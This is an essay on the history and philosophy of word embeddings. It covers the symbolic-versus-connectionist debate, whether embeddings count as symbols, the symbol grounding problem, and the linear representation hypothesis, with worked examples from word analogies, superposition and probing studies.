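In 2000, Paccanaro and Hinton stayed closer to the mathematical sense of "embedding" when they named their method linear relational embedding. It placed concepts in a space so that the relations between them became matrix multiplications. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent presented a neural language model the same year and described it at length in 2003. They called its learned vectors "feature vectors".

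Their model addressed a weakness of the usual method, which counted short sequences of words. As LeCun and his co-authors explain, a vocabulary of V words has about V^N possible sequences of length N. A vocabulary of 10,000 words therefore has about 10^20 possible five-word sequences, and any collection of text lacks almost all of them. Counting also treats each word as an indivisible unit, so an occurrence of "the vet examined the dog" doesn't help to predict "the vet examined the cat". The neural model computed the probability of the next word from the vectors of the preceding ones, so what it learned about "dog" carried over to "cat" if their vectors were similar.

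In 2008, Hinton still had to explain the idea by email to Eugene Charniak, who worked on language at Brown University. Charniak had seen some results in a lecture and asked for the data. He supposed that "reading" might be close to "read" on one variable and close to "writing" on another. Hinton replied that each word became a vector of 100 real values, chosen so that the vectors for the previous words predicted the vector for the next word well. He later posted the exchange online, commenting that if you have a good idea you should publish it.

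Around 2010, language researchers began calling such vectors word embeddings. The term spread quickly after July 2013, when Google released word2vec, a program that made it practical to learn good vectors from very large collections of text. Since then, people have used "embedding" for the learned vector of almost anything, including sentences, images and customers.

In language models, "embedding" now refers to both a token's fixed row in the embedding table and the context-dependent vector at its position in later layers. Only the rows correspond one-to-one to tokens.

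### Thought vectors

In a public question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2014, reported in KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014), Hinton described a new way to translate by representing a whole sentence as a vector. One network, the encoder, reads an English sentence a word at a time. Its final state is the vector, which Hinton called the network's representation of the "thought" that the sentence expresses. A second network, the decoder, starts from this vector and gives probabilities for the first French word. The software picks a word, feeds it back in to get the second, and continues until it picks a full stop. Hinton hoped that training one encoder and one decoder for each language, in all pairings, would lead the vectors to represent thoughts independently of any language.

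The Nature review adopted the term "thought vector". BigDATAwire's *Can Thought Vectors Deliver Human-Level Reasoning?* (2019) traces the promise of thought vectors to a 2015 Royal Society talk in which Hinton discussed converting a sentence into a vector that captures its meaning. It also quotes a practitioner who hoped to extend the technique to paragraphs and entire books.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le's simple system scored 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test, against 33.3 for an established system that translated phrase by phrase. LeCun and colleagues concluded that such results raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires anything like internal symbolic expressions and rules of inference.

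Translation scores weren't enough to support that conclusion. They showed that nobody had to program symbolic expressions into the network, but not what representations had formed in the network during training. The single vector also turned out to be a bottleneck. The review predicted that systems would become much better once they learned to attend to one part of a sentence at a time, and transformers took this further by keeping a vector for every token. People still make one vector for a whole sentence, mostly for search, but they usually call it a sentence embedding.

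### GOFAI and the two camps

Haugeland introduced the name "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence" in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. He told Pagondiotis that he meant the phrase to convey that the research programme had dominated AI for about a quarter of a century but was losing its dominance by the mid-1980s, as connectionism attracted younger scientists.

In his review, McCarthy called the book excellent but objected to its definition of GOFAI. Haugeland had written that GOFAI rests on the theory that thinking is computation. McCarthy replied that it rests only on the theory that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour, and that how people think is a matter for psychologists and physiologists. He saw AI as a branch of computer science, like linear programming, and thought Haugeland had left out logic and expert systems. Haugeland's definition therefore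 attributed a claim about human minds to some researchers who had never made it.

In *Neurons spike back* (2018), the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières observe that today's neural networks are called artificial intelligence although their descent from that field is not straightforward, because the symbolic movement had long "mocked and ostracized" connectionist methods.

Hinton's memories fit this description. Vassilis Galanos (2024) interviewed him for a history of AI at the University of Edinburgh, where Hinton was a student in the 1970s. Hinton recalled that his supervisor kept trying to talk him out of neural networks, and that he kept asking for another six months. Other students said that networks were useless because they couldn't do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself and later resumes where it left off, so Hinton built a network that could. To draw a capital I, defined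 as a T with a stroke across the bottom, the network stored the I, drew the T, then retrieved the I and added the stroke. Its memory worked as a stack, the list on which an ordinary program keeps its unfinished tasks. When he presented this in 1973, the audience wondered why he didn't just do recursion on a computer.

These are one participant's recollections after fifty years, and some of them suggest the opposite. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell thought neural networks were nonsense but was glad to have somebody working on them, and he taught a course with Hinton.

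In those days, Hinton said, "AI" meant symbolic AI, and neural nets were the opposing approach. When networks began to succeed, he tried to stop people calling them AI, but politicians, funders and companies all wanted the name. He applies Haugeland's term for a theory to a group of people, the "good old fashioned AI people", and is irritated that they now ask for a share of government money for AI, which he says was never meant for them.

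After deep learning took off in 2012, advocates of symbolic AI felt excluded. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours hybrids of networks and symbols, defended symbols in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018). In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he complained that deep learning researchers treated symbol manipulation as a dirty word. He had never heard a compelling scientific reason for this and suspected lingering hostility between the two camps.

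### The end of the Nature review

Much of the later argument concerns the last two sentences of the 2015 review. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton predicted that major progress would come from systems that combine representation learning with complex reasoning. They added that deep learning and simple reasoning had long worked in speech and handwriting recognition, but that the field needed new paradigms to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions" with vector operations.

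Marcus reads this passage as a direct attack on symbol manipulation that calls for replacement instead of reconciliation. The passage does call for replacing symbol manipulation as a mechanism, but it keeps reasoning as a goal. In 2021 the same three researchers wrote that symbolic AI had aimed to break knowledge into pieces that recombine easily, and to manipulate abstract variables, types and instances. They wanted neural networks to do all of this with vectors.

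Hinton was harsher on other occasions. Marcus recalls a 2015 talk at Stanford, "Aetherial Symbols", in which Hinton compared symbols to the aether, the medium physicists once thought carried light. Hinton later told European Union leaders that putting more money into symbolic methods would be a huge mistake, like investing in petrol engines in the age of electric cars. Marcus also thought that Hinton's proposal at the end of the Stanford talk looked like a neural implementation of a stack, and so accidentally vindicated symbols. His suspicion is reasonable, given what Hinton had built in 1973.

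Part of the disagreement is over what "symbol" means. For LeCun and his co-authors, a symbol's only property is that it is identical or not identical to another symbol, and it has no internal structure relevant to its use. An embedding can't be a symbol in this sense, because networks compute with the numbers inside the embedding. Marcus defines symbols as patterns that stand for things. He compares embeddings to ASCII, the code in which 01000001 stands for the letter A, and writes that calling something an embedding "doesn't mean it's not a symbol".

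His comparison works for rows of the embedding table but not for the vectors in later layers. It also supports his position less than it might seem to, because Marcus himself distinguishes having symbols from processing them algebraically, for instance by binding a variable to a value, and says that the main issue is the processing.

The same thing happened with the word "hybrid". In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that everyone working in deep learning agrees that human-like AI needs symbolic manipulation. In an essay for Noema, Marcus (2022) called this a walk-back of decades of history. He thought they were refusing to call a system hybrid if it had learned its symbol manipulation, and he answered that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". Under either definition, researchers would still have to test a network to find out whether it has learned to manipulate symbols.

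### When is an internal state a representation?

Philosophers complain that researchers will call almost any internal state a representation. A Plus Magazine article on Bengio's work explains a representation as the way the machine stores a concept, which assumes that the machine has a concept to store. When LeCun and colleagues write that hidden layers represent the inputs, they mean that the layers re-encode them, which every hidden layer does. This usage is harmless as engineering jargon, but it doesn't show that a vector stands for anything, which is one of the things a symbol has to do.

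William Ramsey argued in 2007 that a state does not represent something merely by responding to it reliably. In 2023 Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the part must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

We can apply these conditions to Bar-Hillel's sentence. Suppose a transformer is translating "The box was in the pen" into French, and consider the vector at "pen" after several layers. To test whether this vector contains information about the word's sense, researchers could collect many sentences that use "pen" in either sense and train a simple classifier to tell the senses apart from the vector at "pen" alone. If the classifier succeeded on new sentences, that would show that the information is there, but the model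 might still not use it.

They could test for use with a causal intervention, pushing the vector towards the values typical of fountain pens and leaving everything else unchanged. If the French translation changed from *parc*, a playpen, to *stylo*, a pen for writing, the model was using the information.

Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Suppose the sentence about the microfilm comes first and the writer means a fountain pen, but the vector still has the values typical of playpens and the model writes *parc*. The vector seems to misrepresent the sense of the word, but a sceptic could reply that it correctly registers something else, perhaps that "pen" came soon after "box". A thermostat next to a hot lamp raises the same problem, because its metal strip could be said to misrepresent the temperature of the room or to correctly represent its own.

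Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, among others, settle such cases by asking what function a history of learning or natural selection has given the state, if any. The strip is there to control the room's heating, so it misrepresents the room. Training kept whatever improved the translations, and distinguishing the two senses would have improved them, so the vector plausibly has the function of tracking the sense and has failed at it. The row for "pen" in the embedding table is the same in every sentence, so it can't misrepresent the word's use in this one, although it could misrepresent how people generally use the word.

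Haugeland agreed that nothing can be about the world unless it can be wrong about the world, but he didn't think this was enough. He distinguished derivative meaning, which a thing gets from something else that already has meaning, from original meaning, which it has by itself. He argued that original meaning requires someone who takes responsibility for getting things right and is prepared to give up a whole theory when it fails, and he was confident that computers can't do this. If he was right, the vector and the symbols in a classical program both have at most derivative meaning, so his standard gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

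## Which of a symbol's jobs does an embedding do?

The argument that embeddings are symbols relies on Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol by what a machine does with it, whatever it is made of. A list of 4,096 numbers is a physical pattern, and if a network uses that list to stand for dogs and to access what it has learned about them, the list seems to function as a symbol.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues make a related case about human concepts in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024). Psychologists have found that people accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird", as if category membership were a matter of degree, and that they show similar effects even for "even number", which has a strict definition. Concepts also take part in definitions, analogies and theories. Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can support all of this. A concept, whether "accordion"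 or "things to take from your home in a fire", would be a point in a space of perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions. They present this as a way to unify symbolic and graded accounts of the mind without rejecting the symbolic ones.

An argument from function has to be checked one function at a time. Two of the six jobs on the list, combining into structures and filling a variable, involve several vectors at once. The other four can be checked on a single vector: staying the same, giving access to more information, having an arbitrary form, and standing for something.

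### One row, many vectors

*The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) compares "I deposited money in the bank" with "I fished from the bank". A transformer looks up the same row of the embedding table for "bank" in both sentences, then its layers change the vector to suit the context. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, one for money and one for rivers, and the row for "bank" were (1, 1). If the layers add (2, 0) in the first sentence and (0, 2) in the second, the resulting vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and their cosine similarity is 0.6.

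A classical program would have two symbols, BANK-1 and BANK-2, and a procedure for choosing between them. This requires a list of senses, and linguists have trouble writing one for most words. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, gives the example of "fast" and "swift", whose meanings differ in subtle ways that no firm rule captures. A vector can vary by small amounts, so it can represent such differences without a list of senses.

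The drawback of embeddings is that nothing guarantees an exact match. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, required that a symbol system be able to compare two patterns, judge them alike or different, and act on the result. A network could instead treat two vectors as alike when their cosine passes a threshold, say 0.9, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. But closeness, unlike identity, isn't transitive. Of three vectors at 0, 25 and 50 degrees, each neighbouring pair would match, but the outer two, with a cosine of 0.64, would not.

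Blurred identity does the most harm when a system has to keep track of individuals. Boleda's example is the name Elizabeth Blackburn, which a Nobel-winning biologist shares with a Florida judge. "Elizabeth Blackburn won the Nobel prize" is true only of the biologist, and a vector halfway between the two people represents neither of them.

Santoro and colleagues argue that a symbol can be continuous as long as it belongs to a discrete set. People say the same word at many pitches and volumes, and listeners still recognize it. The rows of an embedding table are a discrete set of this kind. The vectors in later layers can take a vast range of values, so they form a discrete set only if the rest of the network sorts them into one. A language model does this when it generates text, because it picks each token from a fixed vocabulary. This discards the small differences between the vectors that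 might have led to that token, and the model starts from the same embedding row whenever it takes that token as input.

### Almost discrete

Boleda argues that networks also sort their vectors internally when doing so helps with the task, and that language models therefore combine the two traditions. The squashing function from Hinton's family-tree network illustrates how this is possible. Inputs of 0 and 1 give outputs of 0.5 and 0.73, so the unit passes on small differences in that range. Inputs of 6 and 7 give 0.998 and 0.999, so the unit is practically a switch there.

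Her evidence comes mostly from grammar. Bau and colleagues edited individual neurons in a translation network that predates transformers. Changing one neuron's activation at the word "supported" switched the French translation from the past tense, *a appuyé*, to the present, *appuie*. Changing another neuron's activation for "the interested parties" switched the Spanish from the feminine *las partes interesadas* to the masculine *los partidos interesados*. The second edit also changed the meaning, because *partidos* are political parties.

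For Boleda, a network is near-discrete where a small part of it causally handles a single piece of linguistic information in a way that people can interpret. She admits that this definition is fuzzy. Most parts also have several functions. One detailed study of GPT-2 small, an early language model, found this to be true of about 90 per cent of its attention heads, the parallel lookups within each layer. Boleda emphasises the other 10 per cent, because a network can store more by sharing its parts and has no obvious need for specialised ones. Finding any is therefore suggestive, though some of those heads may have further functions that nobody has noticed.

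Even if Boleda is right, her synthesis gives only limited support to the idea that embeddings are symbols. Networks handle properties like tense, number and gender almost discretely, but word meanings, which word embeddings mainly represent, stay spread over many units.

### Fetching by content

Attention returns a blend, while a memory address returns a single stored item, and how much this difference matters depends on the attention head. Boleda describes a head in BERT, a 2018 language model, that links possessives to their nouns. In one sentence, it connects "its" sharply to "plant" across five intervening tokens, which is nearly a classical lookup. Another head in the same model spreads its attention broadly, with no clear pattern.

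Blending becomes a problem when a query matches two things equally well. If a text mentions both Elizabeth Blackburns, the biologist and the judge, and a query fits them equally, each gets half the weight and the attention head returns the average of their vectors. An ordinary address leads to a single cell, even if it's the wrong one. However, attention can find things from an incomplete description, which an address can't do.

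Networks can also learn something closer to an address. When a name occurs twice in a sentence, some attention heads in GPT-2 small detect the repetition and pass on the name's position in the text. Other heads then use that position to avoid the name. The position is arbitrary with respect to the name, just as the address 2047 is to the cell's contents.

A classical symbol also leads to knowledge that isn't in the current text. Vera and Simon compared memory to "an indexed encyclopedia" in which a symbol calls up an entry. A transformer stores much of its knowledge in the weights of the network that follows attention in each layer. Each unit in that network takes the dot product of the residual stream with its input weights and, if the result is high enough, adds its output vector to the stream. Geva and colleagues found a unit in GPT-2 that raises the probability of words like "which" and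 "where". The vector for "dog" activates many units to different degrees, and each contributes a little of the stored knowledge about dogs, so there is no single entry to look up.

### Arbitrary alone, orderly together

A single embedding is arbitrary, as a symbol is, but the relations among embeddings are not. In a toy example, dog is (2, 2, 1), cat is (2, 1, 2) and chair is (0, 0, 3). Moving the first number of each vector to the end makes dog (2, 1, 2), which used to be cat, while cat becomes (1, 2, 2) and chair (0, 3, 0). The dot products are still 8 for dog and cat, 3 for dog and chair, and 6 for cat and chair. If the weights applied to these vectors are reordered to match, the network behaves exactly as before.

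The numbers for "dog" are thus as arbitrary as the name G0047, and only the similarities between vectors carry information. Peirce distinguished symbols, which refer by convention, from icons, which refer by resemblance. The embedding of "dog" doesn't resemble a dog, but the arrangement of many embeddings can resemble the arrangement of the things they stand for. The psychologist Roger Shepard used this idea to study the mind. He represented colours as points, with distances that matched people's judgements of how similar the colours were, and the points formed the familiar colour wheel.

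Embeddings differ from classical symbols mainly in that similar things have similar embeddings, so what a network learns about feeding dogs carries over to cats. If a classical program contains the fact that DOG needs feeding, it can't infer anything about CAT until someone adds a rule about pets.

In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton gives Yascha Mounk an example of thinking that he believes logic can't explain. Someone must choose between two absurd claims: that all dogs are male and all cats female, or the reverse. A logical system would mark both as false, but Hinton says that most men in his culture immediately find the first less wrong. His explanation is that the features they associate with men overlap more with those they associate with dogs than with those they associate with cats.

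The intuition in this example is a stereotype, which shows the problem with generalising in this way. Vectors learned from text absorb whatever associations the text contains, as Santoro and colleagues note. Similarity is also unhelpful when two similar things must stay separate, such as two patients with nearly the same name and history.

Piantadosi and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for their own theory. Many methods for building structures out of vectors start from random ones, because two random high-dimensional vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, their cosine is typically within about 0.01 of zero. This keeps the symbols distinct, but random vectors for dog and cat are no more alike than those for dog and chair.

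They suggest that each task could use its own projection of a shared vector, which keeps only some of the directions. Suppose we add a local code to the toy vectors, so that dog is (2, 2, 1, 3, 0, 0) and cat is (2, 1, 2, 0, 3, 0). The cosine of the full vectors is 0.44. The cosine of the first three numbers is 0.89, so one task can use them to generalise from dogs to cats. The cosine of the last three is 0, so another task can use those to keep dogs and cats apart. A vector can therefore have both a meaningful form and an arbitrary one, although the example doesn't show that trained networks divide their vectors like this.

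### The symbol grounding problem

A transformer's later layers respond to the row for "dog" according to what training has stored about dogs, so by Newell's definition the row designates that stored knowledge. It is less clear whether the row designates dogs themselves. If every dog turned green tomorrow, a trained model that received no new information would still describe brown dogs, as would a classical program with DOG in its database.

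For Vera and Simon, perception and action connect symbols to the world. They distinguished two symbols that can lead to each other by association. Seeing a cat evokes the symbol CAT, which designates the animal, while seeing the written word evokes a separate symbol. A language model trained only on text clearly has something like the symbol for the word, and the dispute is about whether it can have one for the animal.

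This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which Harnad set out in 1990. He asked how the meanings of symbols could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the people who interpret it. In the easier version of his Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary example, a person who already speaks another language might decipher the dictionary by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts. In the harder version, the person is trying to learn a first language from the dictionary and has no other language to draw on.

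In Harnad's solution, a system first needs analogue copies of what it senses, which let it judge how alike two horses look. It also needs learned feature detectors that distinguish horses from everything else, and Harnad thought neural networks were good candidates for learning these. The system then attaches the name "horse" to the detectors' output. Someone who has grounded the names "horse" and "stripes" in this way can learn from a definition that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can recognise the first zebra they see.

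A model that learns from text alone has no such starting point, and turning its words into vectors doesn't supply one, because the vectors come from relations between words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this objection in 2020 with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When one islander faces a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Today's language models give sensible advice about bears, so the story is a poor guide to what learning from text can achieve. A defender of the objection could still say that the advice is about bears only because people read it that way.

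### Replies to the grounding problem

One reply denies that meaning always needs a link to the world. Piantadosi and colleagues illustrate it with a computer that has no built-in fractions and stores each one as a pair of integers. To add (a, b) and (c, d), the program computes (ad + cb, bd), so (1, 2) plus (1, 3) gives (5, 6), or five sixths. The first number in each pair is the numerator only because of how the program uses it. On this view, called conceptual role semantics, a person's concept of a postage stamp likewise gets its meaning from its connections to letters, payment and delivery, and a language model's vectors can get theirs the same way.

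This works well for fractions, but a symbol's role doesn't always determine what it refers to. If someone swapped every English name in Hinton's family trees with its Italian counterpart, the facts would have the same form, so only Hinton's labels make one unit stand for Colin rather than his Italian counterpart. Ordinary language is much less symmetrical, but roles don't always determine reference there either. If every text had used "left" for right and "right" for left, a model would have learned the same relations between the words.

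Another reply is that text carries a surprising amount of the world's structure, because the people who wrote it were describing what they had seen, heard and tasted. Researchers asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to judge the similarity of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations. Its answers correlated strongly with people's, and its judgements reproduced the colour wheel and pitch spiral found in human studies. Other researchers have found linear mappings between the vectors of language models and those of vision models.

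You can't tell from a colour circle alone which point is red, because the circle looks the same after any rotation. But identifying any two colours that aren't opposites fixes both the rotation and the direction, and therefore all the other colours. Piantadosi and colleagues cautiously conclude that language models may learn representations that are easy to ground. This seems about right, and it answers much of Harnad's worry, since his dictionary learner had nothing comparable to work with.

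Hinton replies that predicting the next word well requires understanding. A table of common phrases is enough to guess "chips" after "fish and", but not to predict the first word of an answer to a question, because a system that doesn't understand the question will predict the answer badly. This is a good reason to expect more inside a language model than counts of phrases. It is a weaker argument that embeddings designate things, because a system could track everything relevant in the text and the question of what connects the text to the world would still be open.

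A word's history may connect its embedding to the thing the word refers to. Most people can refer to Julius Caesar although all they know of him comes from words. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, whom Vera and Simon recommend on denotation, argued that a name like his or a word like "dog" refers partly through a chain of earlier uses that goes back to the person or thing. The word "dog" in a model's training text has such a chain. Whether a model can join the chain is disputed, because joining is usually thought to require intending to use the word as others do.

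Engineers can also train embeddings on images. OpenAI's CLIP learns from pictures paired with captions. It turns each picture and caption into a vector, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. A photograph of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" therefore end up close together, which is roughly the connection between name and detector that Harnad asked for. Leading models now take in images as well as text, so the objection that models learn only from text applies to fewer of them. Pictures help less with words like "seven" or "justice", and Vera and Simon thought the link between a symbol and what it denotes could be very indirect even for "China". People probably rely on conceptual roles for much of their vocabulary too.

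### Symbols outside, vectors inside

Hinton agrees that language models understand, but he doesn't think their embeddings are symbols. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he recalled a debate among psychologists over whether people form mental images from something like pixels or use structured symbolic descriptions. He said both sides had mistaken a way of representing things on paper or a screen for the way the brain does it. He guessed that "symbols just exist out there in the external world", and that people's internal operations are on big vectors.

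Hinton is right that writing in symbols doesn't show that we think in them, but the claim about vectors still needs its own evidence. In *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* (On the Media, 2023), he called words "kind of pointers" to vectors of activity, which people use because they can't show one another their brain states. This description fits a transformer's token numbers well. It gives words one of a symbol's classical jobs, access, but places the symbols at the edge of the system.

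Silver and Mitchell take a similar view but give symbols a larger role. They hold that symbols describe thinking but are not its building blocks. People use them to share knowledge, and also to explain their thoughts to themselves, guide reasoning and limit what they consider when they learn. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back does something comparable. The model computes each step with vectors, but the words it has already written affect what comes next.

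Their evidence includes recordings of brain activity while people read single nouns. A program could decode a word's length from these recordings about 100 to 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, but not by 300. Whether the word named a living thing became detectable at 150 to 200 milliseconds, and whether it named something graspable at 200 to 250. Such features of meaning remained detectable until at least 500. In scans made with a different method, the English "house" and the Portuguese "casa" produced nearly the same activity. The brain thus seems to use a word's arbitrary form briefly to reach a longer-lasting pattern for its meaning, much as a transformer uses a token number to look up an embedding. But these methods blur together activity across millimetres or more of brain tissue, so they couldn't reveal a finer symbolic code even if one existed.

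Santoro and colleagues would answer this by looking at behaviour rather than location or format. Following Peirce, they count something as a symbol only for an interpreter who treats its meaning as a convention. A fluent interpreter can accept new conventions, invent them and change them on purpose. In 2021 they judged that language models mainly accepted conventions, for example by correctly conjugating a made-up verb after reading its definition, but those models were far weaker than today's.

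By this standard, the words a model reads and writes are better candidates for its symbols than its vectors are, which is close to Hinton's conclusion. A layer that reads the vector for "dog" can't assign it a different meaning. The whole model can do this with the word, and will call chairs "dogs" for the rest of a conversation if a user asks it to.

### When everything is a symbol

Vera and Simon, by contrast, found symbols nearly everywhere. They were replying to the situated action movement, whose researchers thought that much everyday behaviour comes from direct interaction with one's surroundings and doesn't need symbols. One of the movement's prominent examples was a set of robots by Rodney Brooks that wandered around offices without a central model of the world. The robots' lowest layer of control turned sonar readings into a simple map every second, and stopped the robot if something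 was straight ahead. Vera and Simon called the robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems", because they converted sensory information into symbols and used these to choose movements.

Vera and Simon made the same claim for Pengi, a program that played an arcade game in which bees chase a penguin. Pengi had no names for individual bees and represented only roles such as "the bee that is chasing me", which its designers thought set it apart from symbolic programs. Vera and Simon answered that the phrase denotes whichever bee is chasing, much as "she" denotes different people on different occasions. They were persuasive about Pengi, but they went on to say that a neuron's activation could be a symbol and that DNA represents information symbolically.

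In a reply also titled *Situated Action*, William Clancey (1993) called it a category error to treat brain structures as the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and speak, a view that anticipates Hinton's. Clancey was willing to call both neural maps and smoke signals "symbols", as long as researchers went on to study how they differ.

Touretzky and Pomerleau objected to Vera and Simon's account of symbols, using the example of ALVINN, a network that steered a vehicle. ALVINN passed a 30-by-32-pixel picture of the road through five hidden units to 30 output units that indicated a steering direction. A pattern over the five hidden units depends on the road and affects the steering, so it denotes something in Vera and Simon's sense. Touretzky and Pomerleau argued that this erases the difference between a symbol and a signal. As Wikipedia's *Physical symbol system* quotes them, the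 claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence then becomes "a given, unless one is a dualist or some other sort of mystic". A symbol system can run any program, so the claim amounts to little more than that some program would be intelligent. The claim that symbols are necessary becomes just as hard to deny, since anything intelligent has internal states that respond to its surroundings. Newell and Simon had compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which would be useless to doctors if it counted everything in the body as a germ.

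Touretzky saw a possible place for symbols in connectionism. He and Hinton had built a production system out of artificial neurons, and in *Issues in Symbol Processing* (Touretzky, 1987) he wrote that progress in connectionism might require reimplementing the symbolic level instead of rejecting it. Reimplementing that level only makes sense if some networks lack it.

The same objection applies to anyone who calls embeddings symbols just because they stand for things. By that standard ALVINN already had symbols in 1989, so the success of language models is no further evidence that embeddings are symbols. Someone making a more interesting claim would have to name something language models can do that ALVINN couldn't. ALVINN could use its hidden pattern for a bend in the road only to steer. It couldn't make that pattern part of a larger description, such as a bend after a bridge, or apply to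 it a rule that worked equally well for other patterns.

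## Are concepts stored as directions that can be read and edited?

A programmer can search a classical program's memory for the symbol DOG, delete it, or replace it with CAT. The individual numbers in an embedding seldom mean anything, so they can't be read and edited this way, but many researchers think directions can. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the vector space, and a network's vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. Someone who knew a concept's direction could then detect the concept by projecting the vector onto that direction, and strengthen or weaken it by adding or subtracting some of the direction.

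### King minus man plus woman

The idea first became popular through word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) subtracted word vectors that a network had learned while predicting the next word. The difference between "apple" and "apples" was close to the difference between "car" and "cars". In their most famous example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen".

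Suppose "man" is (1, 4), "woman" is (3, 4) and "king" is (1, 9). Then king − man + woman is (1 − 1 + 3, 9 − 4 + 4), or (3, 9). There may be no word at that point, so the method returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. If this works for many pairs, the step from "man" to "woman" is a direction for gender, which the network learned without gender labels.

On 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", the method got almost 40 per cent right, where guessing would get a small fraction of one per cent. It used an older, slower kind of network than word2vec. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented the faster methods that word2vec uses, and their best vectors reached 65.6 per cent on 19,544 questions about grammar and facts. One set of vectors wrongly completed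 "copper is to Cu as uranium is to" with "plutonium", a close neighbour of uranium but not its chemical symbol.

The paper mentions in brackets that the search left out the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, kept them in and found that the nearest word was the third word of the question 93 per cent of the time, equivalent to answering "king". Linzen acknowledged that a person would also rule out the words in the question. But leaving them out makes it hard to tell whether the arithmetic found the answer or the answer was simply the remaining word closest to "king".

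Linzen therefore tried ignoring the first two words and answering with the nearest neighbour of the third. This got 70 per cent of the plurals right, because a noun's plural is often its closest neighbour. Subtracting the singular-to-plural step instead of adding it still got 45 per cent right. Across all the categories, though, the nearest neighbour was right only about 24 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the full method, so the arithmetic did contribute something. Reversing the questions reduced accuracy on well-known capitals from 90 to 53 per cent, although the step from a capital to its country differs from the reverse step only in sign.

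Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a harder test with 40 kinds of relation. A popular set of vectors that had scored 75 per cent on the earlier test scored under 30 per cent on this one. The method worked best when all the words involved were already close together. It also couldn't answer "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", because it excludes words in the question from the possible answers. Rogers and colleagues suspected that the steps were often too short to reach another word. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) disputes this and attributes the failures mainly to the steps' direction. Steps for different pairs in the same relation were closer to perpendicular than to parallel, although they were more alike than steps for mismatched pairs.

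The arithmetic can be far more accurate on other vectors. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of numbers, then added and subtracted the vectors for whole sequences in the same way. For example, ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ should give ⟨2 5 7⟩, because the second and third sequences differ only in the change from 1 to 5 in second place. The right sequence ranked first 99.2 per cent of the time, even though the input sequences were allowed as answers. Relations between words are much less regular, so some of the failures with word vectors may come from language itself.

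### Reading and editing by arithmetic

To see how the general hypothesis works, take vectors of two numbers. Suppose the direction for "about dogs" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "past tense" is (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. If a sentence is about dogs with strength 3 and in the past tense with strength 2, its vector is

3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, 3.6)

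The dot product of (0.2, 3.6) with the dog direction is 0.12 + 2.88 = 3, and with the past-tense direction it is −0.16 + 2.16 = 2. These projections recover both strengths, although neither 0.2 nor 3.6 means anything by itself. To remove the past tense, we subtract 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) and get (1.8, 2.4). The projection onto the dog direction is still 3, and the projection onto the past-tense direction is now 0.

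This works perfectly because there are only two concepts and their directions are perpendicular. Now suppose the network also has a direction for bridges, (0, 1). The sentence doesn't mention bridges, but its projection onto that direction is 3.6, higher than for either concept it does mention. Adding 5 units of "bridge" would also raise the projection for dogs by 4. This effect is called interference, and it is unavoidable when a network has more concepts than dimensions.

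Interference is much weaker when vectors have many dimensions, because random directions are then nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, a concept with strength 3 typically changes the projection for an unrelated concept by about 0.05. With 20 such concepts present at once, these errors typically add up to about 0.2, but with 1,000 they would add up to about 1.5, half the strength of a single concept. A network can therefore represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are present at a time. Researchers call this idea the superposition hypothesis.

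### Where the hypothesis holds

Researchers have found directions for many concepts, including the sentiment of a film review, the latitude and longitude of places, and political perspective. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers in 2025 that used the hypothesis's name, compared with 11 in 2023. They think there is no single answer to whether the hypothesis is true, because a concept can have a direction in one model, layer or set of texts but not in another.

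Whether researchers find a direction also depends on which concept they look for. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. They trained linear probes, classifiers that use only a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, to identify what was on each square. Probes for black and white discs were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player to move and of the opponent, were right 99 per cent of the time. The model had a direction for whose disc was on a square, but a person watching the game would have looked for the disc's colour first.

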